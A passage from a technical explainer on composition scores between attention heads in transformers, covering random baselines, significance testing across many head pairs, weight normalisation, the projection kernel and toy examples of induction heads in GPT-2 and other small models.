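Elhage and colleagues also froze the attention weights and measured how much virtual heads reduce the loss. After the correction showed that the composition scores were faulty, this experiment became the better evidence that V-composition mattered little in this model, because it measured the loss directly and used no norms.

Elhage and colleagues divided the effect of the individual heads by layer, and the result suggested concentrating on the second layer. This is compatible with an important role for K-composition, because the second-layer heads kept their attention weights from the intact model. Those weights included whatever the previous-token head had contributed, so the benefit of induction counted as part of the second-layer heads' individual effect. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads might matter more in larger models. They also noted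 that variants of the method could isolate Q- or K-composition, but reported results only for V-composition. So when the scores turned out to be wrong, no similar experiment supported their original claim that the model had no significant Q-composition.

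## How high would a score be by chance?

Two unrelated heads still get a composition score above zero, because random directions in the residual stream are almost never exactly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues allowed for this by subtracting the average score of random matrices from each score in their diagram. That average is easy to derive, but judging whether a score is high also requires knowing the highest possible score and how much scores vary by chance, both of which depend on the heads' singular values.

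### The average for unrelated heads

The squared composition score is a weighted average of squared cosines, $(v_i \cdot u_j)^2$, between the directions $v_i$ that the later head reads and the directions $u_j$ that the earlier head writes. Suppose the two heads are randomly oriented in a stream of $d$ dimensions. Take one pair of directions and choose $d$ perpendicular axes, with $v_i$ as the first. Since $u_j$ has length 1, its squared components along these axes add up to 1. A random orientation favours no axis, so each squared component averages $1/d$. The component along the first axis is the cosine, and the weights in the squared score add up to 1, so

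$$\mathbb{E}\left[C^2\right] = \frac{1}{d}$$

This holds whatever the singular values are. For $d = 768$, the average squared score is 0.0013, and its square root, a typical score, is about 0.036. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical score would be about 0.016, so raw scores from models of different widths are not comparable.

### The score for complete overlap

Two heads that use the same 64 directions with equal strength score only 1/8, or 0.125, even though they overlap completely. If they shared half their directions and the rest were perpendicular, they would score 0.088. That is well above the chance level of 0.036, though it looks negligible on a scale from 0 to 1.

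When the singular values are unequal, the maximum is higher. The heads reach it when they use the same directions and also rank them in the same order of strength:

$$C_{\max}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \tau_i^2 \sigma_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \tau_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)}$$

Here $\tau_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the two heads' singular values, each sorted from largest to smallest. The blog post *formalizing composition* describes Nick Turner and Jack Strand's variant of the score, which uses this maximum as its scale.

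### How much chance scores vary

The squared score varies more by chance when one direction dominates each head, because it is then essentially a single squared cosine. If both heads instead have 64 equally strong directions, the squared score is the average of 4,096 squared cosines, and most of the random variation cancels out.

To describe the cases in between, define a head's effective number of directions as

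$$n = \frac{\left(\sum_j \sigma_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^4}$$

It is 64 for 64 equal singular values and close to 1 when one value dominates. Known averages for the entries of a random rotation then give the variance of the squared score, relative to its squared mean:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C^2)}{(1/d)^2} = \frac{2\,(d/n_A - 1)\,(d/n_B - 1)}{(d-1)(d+2)}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ belong to the earlier and later head. If both are much smaller than $d$, this is roughly $2/(n_A n_B)$. For equal singular values, it agrees with the variance that Yamagiwa and colleagues derived for a related overlap measure, the projection kernel. With $d = 768$, the results are:

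| Equally strong directions in each head | Standard deviation of the squared score, as a share of its mean | Score for complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2% | 0.125 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 141% | 1 |

If one head has a single dominant direction and the other has 64 equal ones, the standard deviation is 17%.

A score of 0.09 is therefore stronger evidence for some pairs of heads than for others. If both heads have 64 equally strong directions, it is far outside the range of chance and indicates that they share about half their subspace. But about 1% of unrelated pairs would score higher if each head had one dominant direction.

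Statistical significance doesn't make a connection important. For two heads with 64 equal directions, a score of 0.038 is more than five standard deviations above chance. But the sum of their squared cosines is about 5.9, compared with 5.3 for random heads and 64 for complete overlap, and it would be hard to build an induction circuit on such a small difference from chance.

### Choosing a random baseline

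The most common baseline uses random matrices of the same shape, usually with entries drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A head's OV matrix is 768 × 768, but it has at most 64 non-zero singular values because it is the product of two thin matrices. Multiplying thin random matrices reproduces this limit. The singular values of the product are fairly even, and the squared score averages 1/768 and varies by about 2.4% of that mean. Filling whole 768 × 768 matrices with random numbers instead almost always gives 768 non-zero singular values. The average squared score is the same, but the variation falls to about 0.2%, so trivial differences would look highly significant.

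Thin random matrices are a better baseline, but they don't reproduce the uneven singular values that a trained head may have. Suppose unrelated heads each have one dominant direction, and a researcher flags any pair whose squared score is more than three standard deviations above the Gaussian average. About 30% of pairs would be flagged. With ten equal directions per head, the share would be nearly as high. Matching the standard deviation of the model's weights doesn't help, because the composition score divides out the overall size of each matrix.

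Random rotations solve this particular problem. The researcher keeps both trained matrices, inserts a random rotation $R$ between them, and calculates

$$\frac{\|B R A\|}{\|B\|\,\|A\|}$$

many times. Each rotation preserves both heads' singular values but destroys any learned relation between what one writes and what the other reads. The proportion of rotations that score at least as high as the real pair is an estimate of how often chance would produce such a score.

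Random rotations make all 768 dimensions equally likely to be used, but trained models probably don't use them equally. Elhage and colleagues found that, in wide models, token embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. If two unrelated heads both used only the same 192 dimensions, their average squared score would be 1/192 and a typical score would be 0.072, twice the usual chance level. A high score against the random-rotation baseline may therefore show only that both heads share the heavily used dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using their reference distribution for random subspaces as a significance test, and recommend baselines built from the observed weights for comparing different kinds of connection.

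An untrained copy of the model is another possible control, but it adds little for composition scores. Its weights are usually independent random numbers, so it behaves much like a collection of thin random matrices, with the same average score and the same small variation. It is useful mainly for checking the software, since a correct program should return scores close to 0.036. Untrained controls can be more informative for other methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that a popular method for finding interpretable features also works on models that have learned nothing.

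The remaining option is to compare a pair with other pairs of trained heads in the same two layers. These pairs face the same crowding in the stream, which random matrices don't reproduce. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* makes this kind of comparison, showing other heads alongside those of the induction circuit. Keeping to the same layers matters because Yamagiwa and colleagues found that composition scores in the smallest GPT-2 model are often high between distant layers, such as for V-composition from layer 1 to layer 11.

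In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, each pair shares its earlier head with 11 other pairs and its later head with another 11. If a previous-token head scores highly with all 12 later heads, its score with one of them is weak evidence about that head in particular. If it scores highly with only two, and both behave like induction heads, the evidence is much stronger. Some of the other pairs may really compose, though, which raises the baseline and can hide a genuine connection. There are also too few pairs to estimate very small probabilities.

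It makes sense to compare a pair's score with both random rotations and other trained pairs, because each comparison helps rule out a different explanation for a high score. A score that is high only relative to random rotations may just reflect crowding in the residual stream, while one that is high only relative to other trained pairs may reflect uneven singular values.

### What the software subtracts

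Researchers who use standard software may have to supply the baseline themselves. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, has a function that returns the composition scores of all pairs of heads. Its documentation page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, refers to the 2021 formulas but mentions no random baseline. The function's code, shown in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, passes the heads' matrices to a helper that calculates the scores. It then sets the score to zero for any pair whose second head is not in a later layer than the first, but subtracts nothing for chance.

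For the smallest GPT-2 model, the function returns 144 × 144 = 20,736 numbers, but only 9,504 belong to real pairs and the rest are zeros. Averaging the whole array to get a baseline would therefore give less than half the true average.

### Do most heads compose less than random matrices?

Elhage and colleagues remarked beside their original diagram that most attention heads have much smaller composition than random matrices. Training may cause this, because unrelated heads interfere with each other slightly and a model could reduce this noise by moving their directions further apart than they would be by chance. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* fits this explanation. In its two-layer model, the induction heads' K-composition scores with other first-layer heads dropped in the later stages of training. If most pairs do score below chance, even a score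 of 0.036 may be unusually high for a trained model, which is another reason to look at neighbouring pairs.

However, a pair of heads can score below the average without any such separation. When each head has one dominant direction, about two thirds of unrelated pairs score below the average of 0.036, because a few high scores pull it up.

The error in the original diagram makes the remark even harder to interpret. For two unrelated heads with 64 equal directions, the faulty library typically calculated 8/768, or about 0.010. Elhage and colleagues do not say whether they used the same library to calculate the random baseline. If they did not, most pairs would have appeared to compose less than random matrices, whatever the model had learned. If they did, the remark concerns a product of two comparisons, only one of which measures composition. Olah's correction neither repeats nor withdraws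 the remark, so the remark is weak evidence that trained heads avoid one another.

### Searching through thousands of pairs

Even a good baseline gives the probability of a high score for a single pair of heads, but researchers usually search many pairs. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs for each type of composition. If an unrelated pair has a 1% chance of reaching a certain score, one or two pairs of each type will reach it by chance, or about four across all three types. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 9,504 pairs per type, about 95 of each type will reach it.

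The Bonferroni correction, a cautious remedy, divides the acceptable probability of any false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep that probability at 5% within one type of composition, a pair needs a chance probability below 0.00035 in the two-layer model and below 0.0000053 in GPT-2. Estimating a probability that small takes at least 190,000 random rotations per pair, or fewer if the researcher approximates the tail of the distribution with a formula.

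A single cutoff for the raw score cannot reliably separate real connections from chance. Among 9,504 pairs of unrelated heads, where each head has one dominant direction, the highest score would typically be about 0.14. Two heads with 64 equal directions cannot reach that score even if they overlap completely. Ranking by raw score could place a chance overlap above a complete one. A diagram of the 20 highest scores would show 20 connections even if the model were untrained.

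Researchers can instead measure how often a whole procedure produces false positives. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) did this for a different method, which infers from a head's weights which relations between tokens it implements. In the largest GPT-2 model, the method classified 250 of 1,200 trained heads as relation heads, but only 5 of 1,200 random matrices. In five other models, it classified no random matrices as relation heads. The equivalent for composition scores would be to apply random rotations to every pair of heads and count how many pairs pass the chosen cutoff.

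Researchers can also make far fewer comparisons by choosing the heads before calculating any composition scores. Attention on repeated random tokens can identify candidate induction heads, and attention one place back can identify previous-token heads. With two of each, there are four K-composition scores to test instead of 144, so a chance probability of about 1% for one pair is enough. Elhage and colleagues instead picked out heads from a diagram of 432 scores and then examined their attention. Their later tests on random tokens made chance a much less likely explanation, but the high scores alone would have been weaker evidence than the same scores for pairs chosen in advance.

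## How far does the score depend on how the weights are normalised?

Dividing by $\|B\|\,\|A\|$ removes the overall size of the two heads' matrices from the composition score but keeps the differences in size between directions within each matrix. Two heads that use the same directions can therefore score high or low, depending on how strongly each uses them. Other ways of normalising the weights give different results, so the choice can determine which heads appear connected.

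### Two heads with singular values of 3 and 1

Suppose an earlier head writes along two perpendicular directions, a strong one with singular value 3 and a weak one with singular value 1. A later head reads along two perpendicular directions with the same singular values. Each matrix has a squared norm of 9 + 1 = 10, so the squared composition score is the squared norm of their product divided by 100.

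If the strong directions coincide and the weak directions coincide, the squared norm of the product is 9 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 82, and the score is 0.906. If only the strong directions coincide, and the weak ones are perpendicular to everything in the other head, the squared norm is 81 and the score is 0.900. If only the weak directions coincide, the squared norm is 1 and the score is 0.100.

The earlier head's strong direction can also be the later head's weak one, and vice versa. The squared norm is then 9 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 18, and the score is 0.424, even though both heads use the same two-dimensional subspace.

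The table gives these scores alongside two alternatives, Nick Turner and Jack Strand's variant and the projection kernel:

| What coincides | Composition score | Turner and Strand's variant | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions, strong with strong | 0.906 | 1.000 | 2 |
| The strong directions only | 0.900 | 0.994 | 1 |
| The weak directions only | 0.100 | 0.110 | 1 |
| Both directions, strong with weak | 0.424 | 0.469 | 2 |

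The composition score is high here when the strong directions line up, and the weak ones hardly affect it. This makes sense for K-composition, because the later head's attention depends on how strongly the earlier head writes a signal and how strongly the later head's keys and queries respond to it. A signal that is weak on both sides changes the attention score very little.

### Dividing by the highest possible score

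Instead of dividing by $\|B\|\,\|A\|$, Turner and Strand divide by the largest norm that the product could have, given the two heads' singular values:

$$\frac{\|BA\|}{\sqrt{\sum_i \tau_i^2 \sigma_i^2}}$$

In the example this denominator is $\sqrt{82}$ instead of 10, so every score rises by about 10%. The four arrangements keep their order, because both denominators are constant for a given pair of heads. Strong composition now means the heads are close to their best possible alignment. Heads that share only the strong direction still score 0.994.

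The change matters more when researchers compare pairs with different singular values. Two heads that share 64 equally strong directions have a composition score of 0.125, which Turner and Strand's variant raises to 1. Two heads with a single shared direction score 1 on both measures. The variant gives every complete overlap a score of 1, as long as both heads rank the directions in the same order.

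However, the chance level now differs from pair to pair. In a 768-dimensional stream, unrelated heads with one direction each would typically score 0.036 on the variant, while unrelated heads with 64 equal directions would score 0.29. A score of 0.2 would therefore be far above chance for the first pair but below chance for the second. Random rotations avoid this problem. A rotation leaves both denominators unchanged, so the proportion of rotations that score as high as the real pair is the same with either denominator, and the choice matters only for ranking raw scores.

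### Counting shared dimensions with the projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues proposed leaving out the singular values and using the projection kernel, an existing measure of the overlap between subspaces. For K-composition, it compares the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head writes to with the 64-dimensional subspace that the later head's keys read from.

To calculate it, one first finds the unit vector in each subspace that makes the smallest possible angle with a unit vector in the other. One then looks for the next smallest angle, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and continues until there are 64 angles, which mathematicians call principal angles. The projection kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

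$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i = \|U^T V\|^2$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ can be any perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, so there is no need to find the angles one by one. The result runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. If the subspaces share some dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, the result is the number of shared dimensions.

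In the example with two directions, the projection kernel is 2 when the heads share both directions, whether one head's strong direction lines up with the other's strong direction or its weak one. It is 1 when the heads share only one direction, whether strong or weak. By this measure, strong composition means that the heads share many dimensions, however strongly they use them.

If we set every singular value of both heads to 1, the projection kernel is $\mathrm{PK} = (64\, C)^2$, where $C$ is the composition score of the resulting matrices. For heads whose singular values are all equal, the composition score, Turner and Strand's variant and the projection kernel rank pairs in the same order. The three measures disagree only because trained heads use some directions more strongly than others.

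These differences in strength arise partly because the projection kernel uses only the earlier head's output weights and the later head's key weights. The K-composition score uses the full QK and OV matrices, so the later head's query weights and the earlier head's value weights also affect the singular values. If the queries hardly use something that the keys read, it contributes little to the composition score.

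*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses a simpler measure, the largest cosine between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Applied to the whole subspaces in the example, it would be 1 in all four arrangements, because one shared direction is enough. It can also be high by chance, since two unrelated 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream usually contain a pair of vectors with a cosine of about 0.55.

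### A strong direction can dilute the score

In the smallest GPT-2 model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that QK matrices have large norms in the first layer and smaller ones in later layers, while the norms of OV matrices gradually increase with depth. They suspect that these differences make composition scores hard to compare.

Overall size cannot be the whole explanation, because dividing by the norms removes it. But a norm can also grow because a single direction gets stronger. Suppose a later head has singular values 3 and 1, and the earlier head writes only along the weaker direction. The score is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.316. If the later head's larger singular value grows from 3 to 6, the score falls to $1/\sqrt{37}$, or 0.164, although the later head still reads the earlier head's output exactly as before.

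The V-composition scores fit this pattern. Across all 9,504 pairs of heads in the model, the score tends to fall as its denominator rises, with a rank correlation of −0.386. A rank correlation compares the order of two sets of numbers and runs from −1 to 1. But this correlation does not show that large norms lower the score. Both matrices in V-composition are OV matrices, whose norms grow with depth, so the largest denominators generally belong to pairs of late heads, which may overlap less for other reasons.

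Yamagiwa and colleagues also looked at how much of a high score comes from a few directions. The squared score is a sum of 4,096 terms, one for each pairing of the 64 directions in one head with the 64 in the other. For most of the five highest-scoring pairs of each type, between 10 and 100 terms supplied most of the total. One exception involved the induction head L6H9 (head 9 in layer 6, counting from zero). The singular values of its QK matrix are more similar in size, as is common in the middle layers.

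Chance scores vary most for heads with a few dominant directions. This may be partly why many of the heads with the highest composition scores in this model are early-layer heads with no known function.

### Layer normalisation and centring

Elhage and colleagues left layer normalisation out of their analysis because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling factor that varies with the input. Anyone calculating scores for a model such as GPT-2 has to decide whether to do this merging first.

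Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by the standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Folding moves the learned factors into the weights that read the result, so the key weights become

$$W_K' = W_K\, D_\gamma\, C_d$$

where $D_\gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of the learned factors and $C_d$ subtracts the mean. Researchers can also centre a head's output weights, which means multiplying them by $C_d$, because the next layer normalisation would subtract the mean anyway. Neither step changes the model's output.

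Folding layer norm's learned factors into the weights can still change the scores. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, each matrix has rank one, and we ignore the subtraction of the mean. One earlier head writes only to the first dimension and another only to the second. If the later head's keys read both dimensions equally, both earlier heads score 0.707. If the learned factors are 3 and 1, the folded keys read the first dimension three times as strongly as the second, and the scores become 0.949 and 0.316.

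Centring the weights affects the scores of heads whose output includes a component with the same value in every dimension. Layer normalisation removes this component before later heads read the output, but a score from uncentred weights may still count it as overlap.

To measure the size of these effects, Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each type of composition in the smallest GPT-2 model, before and after folding and centring. The table shows how many pairs appeared in both lists:

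| | Q-composition | K-composition | V-composition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 57 of 60 |
| Composition score | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 16 of 60 |

Most of the strongest K-composition links in one list are therefore missing from the other, though both describe the same model. The other scores changed too. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared every combination of query, key, value and output weights. The average correlation between the original and processed scores was 0.989 for the projection kernel, but as low as 0.546 in one combination for the composition score. After processing, many pairs of heads appeared in both the Q- and K-composition lists, so the score distinguished less clearly between the two types of composition.

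Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that the projection kernel's stability may mean it captures intrinsic properties of the heads, but a stable score can still be inaccurate. In GPT-2 the learned factors lie between one head's output and the next head's keys, so a product of the original weights leaves out a step of the computation. The folded weights are therefore a better basis for the score, and the large change that folding makes to composition scores is a reason to distrust those computed from the original weights.

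The definition of the projection kernel doesn't guarantee stability either, so its stability in GPT-2 is an observation about that model's weights. In the two-dimensional example, the kernel would start at 0.5 for both earlier heads and change to 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Rotating the whole residual stream changes neither the kernel nor the composition score, but stretching some dimensions can change the angles on which both depend.

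A software library's default settings can determine this choice without the researcher noticing. Version 2.16.1 of TransformerLens folded and centred the weights by default when it loaded a model. Version 3.0.0, released in April 2026, introduced a replacement loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the older behaviour, and version 4.0.0 removed the old loader in September. Two researchers studying the same GPT-2 model with different versions could therefore get largely different lists of top composition scores. Researchers who publish a score need to state which weights they computed it from.

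### Previous-token and induction heads in a two-layer model

The case closest to the original use of composition scores is a two-layer model without MLPs. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested one with eight heads per layer. They used attention patterns to pick the two strongest previous-token heads in the first layer and the two strongest induction heads in the second. They calculated K-composition scores and projection kernels for the pairs and subtracted from each value the average for random matrices.

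The projection kernel was high for two pairs of heads, which linked the two previous-token heads to the top induction head. The composition score was high for one of these pairs and low for the other. It also gave relatively larger values to many other pairs, so the known connection stood out less.

A researcher who used only the composition score would probably have concluded that the top induction head had one source instead of two. If the second connection is real, its low composition score is misleading. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not test the connection by changing the second previous-token head's output and measuring the effect on induction, so the model may make little use of the overlap between the subspaces.

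Neither previous-token head had a high projection kernel with the second induction head. That head still has the attention pattern of an induction head, so even the clearer measure does not show where its matching information comes from.

### How far the two measures agree in GPT-2

Across all pairs of heads in the smallest GPT-2 model, the composition score and the projection kernel mostly agree. Their rank correlation is 0.844 for K-composition, 0.885 for Q-composition and 0.866 for V-composition. But among pairs in the top 3% on at least one measure, the correlation for K-composition is −0.110.

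Much of this drop comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair with a middling value on one measure enters the group only if it is high on the other, which weakens any positive correlation within the group. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution with an overall rank correlation of 0.844, a rough calculation puts the correlation within such a group close to zero. The −0.110 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the two measures conflict specifically among high scores.

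The disagreement still matters because researchers usually look only at the highest scores. Many pairs that ranked in the top 3% only by composition score had small projection kernels, so they shared only a few strong directions.

Yamagiwa and colleagues drew a diagram of the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads for each type of composition, 60 in all. They had labels for 36 of the model's 144 heads, covering seven known functions. With the projection kernel, 18 of the 60 connections joined two labelled heads. With the composition score, only 3 did, and none did after folding and centring. By this measure, the folded and centred weights did not improve the composition score, even though they better represent the model's computation.

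Both diagrams contained links from previous-token heads to induction heads, but the one made with the projection kernel had more. High projection kernel values were not specific to induction. L4H11, the strongest previous-token head, had high values with many later heads, and so did L4H7, which is not a previous-token head.

### Detecting labelled heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared the measures by going down the full list of pairs from the highest score to the lowest. At each point, they calculated precision (the share of heads found so far that had labels) and recall (the share of all labelled heads found so far). They summarised the result as the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of heads that have labels for a random one.

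They repeated the test on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, two other small language models. They also included a simplified composition score, which multiplies the later head's key weights directly by the earlier head's output weights and leaves out the query and value weights. The results for K-composition were:

| Model | Labelled heads | Random order (approximate) | Composition score | Simplified score | Projection kernel |
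|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 36 of 144 | 0.25 | 0.352 | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| BLOOM-560M | 44 of 384 | 0.11 | 0.157 | 0.261 | 0.283 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 41 of 336 | 0.12 | 0.275 | 0.379 | 0.369 |

The projection kernel did better than the standard composition score in all three models, but results for the simplified score make the reason less clear. The simplified score still gives more weight to directions with larger singular values. If this weighting were the main problem, the simplified score should do about as badly as the standard one, as it did in GPT-2. In BLOOM, however, it came close to the projection kernel, and in Qwen2 it did slightly better than the kernel. In those two models, most of the improvement came from leaving out the query and value weights.

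The simplified score has its own flaw because it depends on how the weights are split between queries and keys, which is partly arbitrary. If we double one of the 64 components of every key and halve the matching component of every query, the attention scores, the standard composition score and the projection kernel all stay the same, but the simplified score can change.

The projection kernel did not always outperform the standard composition score either. In Qwen2, the standard score was slightly better for V-composition, at 0.156 against 0.137.

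A related question was whether heads with the same function use similar subspaces. In GPT-2, the projection kernel picked out pairs of induction heads by their key weights far better than the composition score did, with an area of 0.685 against 0.066. The induction heads' keys therefore seem to read much the same part of the residual stream, as expected if they read the same kind of mark. For previous-token heads, the composition score did better on average, at 0.049 against 0.019, but the projection kernel did better on their output weights, which are the weights that matter for K-composition with a later head.

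### Labels from one task

The detection test measures agreement with a set of labels, most of which came from studies of a single task, choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may pick up real connections that play no part in this task. The test would count these as mistakes.

The labels also cover much more than induction. In GPT-2, 10 of the 36 labelled heads are previous-token heads and 6 are induction heads, while most of the others have functions specific to choosing names. A measure could therefore do better at K-composition by ranking pairs of name-choosing heads higher, without finding any more links to induction heads. The test counts labelled heads, not correct connections, so a high score between two labelled heads that never interact would also improve the result.

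Some labels are uncertain. Yamagiwa and colleagues reassigned the previous-token and induction labels according to attention on repeated random tokens, and only two of the four induction heads from the original study of the name task kept that label. They also gave each head only one label, although some heads have several functions. L10H7, for example, is labelled as lowering the probability of names but also has a fairly high induction score.

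Even within the name task, the projection kernel misses some known connections. Duplicate-token and induction heads send information to the keys of heads that help the model avoid the repeated name. These pairs have small projection kernels and do not appear even among the top 30 for each type of composition. All three models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the comparison does not show how the measures behave in large models.

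### What the projection kernel loses by ignoring weight size

In the example with singular values of 3 and 1, the projection kernel is 1 whether the heads share their strong directions or their weak ones. But the product of the matrices is nine times as large when they share the strong ones. For K-composition with similar inputs, the earlier head's typical contribution to the attention score is also nine times as large. A high projection kernel could therefore come from many shared directions that barely affect where the later head attends.

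The problem would be worse if heads had many directions with singular values close to zero, since each of these would count as much as the strongest direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked for this in GPT-2 and found that every query, key, value and output matrix had the full numerical rank of 64. They also calculated an effective rank, which is 64 if all the singular values are equal and close to 1 if one dominates. The average was fairly close to 64, although some heads were noticeably lower, especially in their output weights.

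This is only partly reassuring. Their effective rank uses the singular values themselves, while the composition score depends on the squares of those values, which are more uneven. For singular values of 3 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75, but the effective number of directions calculated from the squares is 1.22. They also checked the four weight matrices separately, whereas attention depends on the product of the query and key weights, whose singular values can be more uneven than those of either matrix.

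A real connection may also use only a few directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite earlier work on the name task that found high composition scores between heads known to work together, even when the scores were calculated from a few singular vectors. An induction head needs a reliable signal about the previous token, but it may not need to share most of its 64 dimensions with the head that supplies that signal. If the two heads share three strong directions and no others, their projection kernel will be below 5.3, the average for unrelated heads.

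Leaving out the query weights causes a further problem in models whose heads share keys. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has 14 query heads per layer but only two sets of key and value weights, and many recent large models use similar arrangements to run faster. Later heads that share a set of keys all have the same projection kernel for K-composition with a given previous-token head, even if only one of them performs induction. The composition score includes each head's own query weights, so in principle it can distinguish them.

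Another option keeps the strengths of the directions but bases them partly on real inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) represents what each head reads or writes as an ellipsoid, using the data to weight its axes. The similarity between two heads is 1 if their ellipsoids match and 0 if they lie in completely separate subspaces. The method compares what different heads read, or what they write, so it is not itself a composition score. A composition score could use a similar weighting to discount directions that rarely occur in real text, but it would then depend on the choice of text as well as the model's weights.

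## Does a high score show that two heads work in two steps?

Suppose a K-composition score is far above every baseline and stays high however a researcher normalises the weights. The later head's keys can then read what the earlier head writes. To conclude that the later head performs induction, the researcher also has to assume that:

- the earlier head attends to the token just before the current one;
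- it writes that token's identity, using directions that real text actually fills;
- the later head's query carries the current token's identity in a form that raises the attention score when the two tokens match;
- this increase outweighs everything else in the attention score;
- the later head copies the token it attends to.

The K-composition score doesn't test any of these assumptions, so a pair of heads can violate any of them and still score as highly as a working induction circuit.

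### One score, five behaviours

A very small model can illustrate this. Its vocabulary is a start token and four words, and its text is the start token followed by "Mr Potter Mrs Dursley Mrs". The embeddings of the four words are perpendicular unit vectors. For each word, a previous-token head writes a mark at the next position. Each word has its own mark, which is a unit vector perpendicular to the embeddings and to the other marks. The later head's QK matrix adds 5 to the attention score wherever the mark matches the current token, and 0 elsewhere.

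The OV matrix has four singular values equal to 1, and the QK matrix has four equal to 5. The K-composition score is therefore 10 / (10 × 2) = 0.5, the highest possible for matrices with these singular values. At the last "Mrs", the later head puts nearly all its attention on "Dursley", as an induction head should.

The table compares this head with four altered versions. The last column gives the eigenvalue statistic of the composed matrix, the test that Elhage and colleagues used to check for matching.

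| Version | Attention on "Dursley" | Attention on "Potter" | K-composition score | Eigenvalue statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working induction head | 96.7% | 0.7% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Query rotated, so that "Mrs" looks for the mark of "Mr" | 0.7% | 96.7% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Query reversed in sign | 0.1% | 20.0% | 0.5 | −1 |
| Earlier head attends to its own position | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5 | 1 |
| QK matrix ten times smaller | 24.8% | 15.0% | 0.5 | 1 |

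### Rotating or reversing the query

The score stays the same in the rotated and reversed versions for a general reason. Write $M = W_{QK} W_{OV}^h$ for the composed matrix, and let $R$ be any rotation of the residual stream, so that $R^T R = I$. Rotating the query side of the later head replaces $W_{QK}$ with $R\,W_{QK}$, and hence $M$ with $RM$. The norm of the new product is

$$\|RM\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(M^T R^T R\, M) = \mathrm{tr}(M^T M) = \|M\|^2$$

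The same step shows that $\|R\,W_{QK}\| = \|W_{QK}\|$, and the earlier head's matrix has not changed, so the numerator and denominator of the score both stay the same. Reversing the sign of the query is the case $R = -I$, which satisfies the same condition.

No choice of baseline or normalisation fixes this. Random-rotation baselines insert rotations between the two heads, so a further rotation on the outside cancels in the same way. Turner and Strand's denominator depends only on singular values, which $R$ does not change. The projection kernel for K-composition does not use the query weights.

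Very few of the heads that share a given score would match tokens correctly. Suppose a working head's composed matrix maps each of 64 directions in a 768-dimensional residual stream back to itself. Randomly rotating the query side leaves the score unchanged, but the average match along those directions typically shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size and is negative half the time.

Training does not pick rotations at random, so if a head's keys read previous-token marks, the connection has presumably been useful. One obvious use is to look for the current token among those marks. A head could also use them to attend to whatever follows a full stop, regardless of the current token. That head would not perform induction, but its keys would read the same marks and its K-composition score could be just as high.

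### A head that attends to its own position

The eigenvalue test detects the rotated and reversed heads, but it gives a perfect result when the earlier head attends to the current token. This happens because $M$ leaves out the earlier head's attention. The K-composition term is then $e_i^T M\, e_j$, which compares the two tokens without the one-token shift. In the example, the later head gives 49.3% of its attention to each "Mrs", including the current one, and almost none to "Dursley".

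The smallest GPT-2 model contains heads of roughly this kind, which Yamagiwa and colleagues call identity heads. The output of one of them, L4H7, overlaps with the keys of many later heads. To compare earlier heads on this overlap, the researchers measured it with the projection kernel. For each later head, they found the earlier head whose output overlaps most with its keys and added the value to that earlier head's total. L4H7 had the largest total, 263.9, followed by L4H11, the model's strongest previous-token head, with 191.9. Since one pair can contribute at most 64, L4H7 must be the top match for at least five later heads.

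L4H7 may still shift some information between positions. On repeated random tokens, it gives its own position an average of only 35.8% of its attention, compared with 96.6% for L0H3, the clearest identity head in the model. L4H7 is not among the ten heads that attend most to the previous token. The tenth gives that token 33.0% of its attention, so L4H7 gives it less than that, but perhaps not much less.

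L1H11 is a clearer example. It gives 90.0% of its attention to its own position, so it can move very little information from other positions. It still has the fourth-largest total for keys, 135.8, and is the closest source for at least three later heads.

BLOOM-560M has an even larger hub, L6H3, which gives 63.8% of its attention to its own position. Its total of 627.1 means it is the closest source for the keys of at least ten later heads. The four strongest previous-token heads in that model, which all give at least 97% of their attention to the previous token, are not among the top ten sources. The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat because it credits only the closest source. Several previous-token heads with similar outputs would divide the credit, and a source that is almost as close as the closest gets none.

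Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated these totals only for the projection kernel, so it is unclear whether L4H7 stands out as much by composition score. Guessing is risky because the two measures agree poorly among the highest-scoring pairs in this model. The totals would be easy to calculate for composition scores, but the underlying problem would remain, since neither measure includes the earlier head's attention.

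### What later heads may be reading from L4H7

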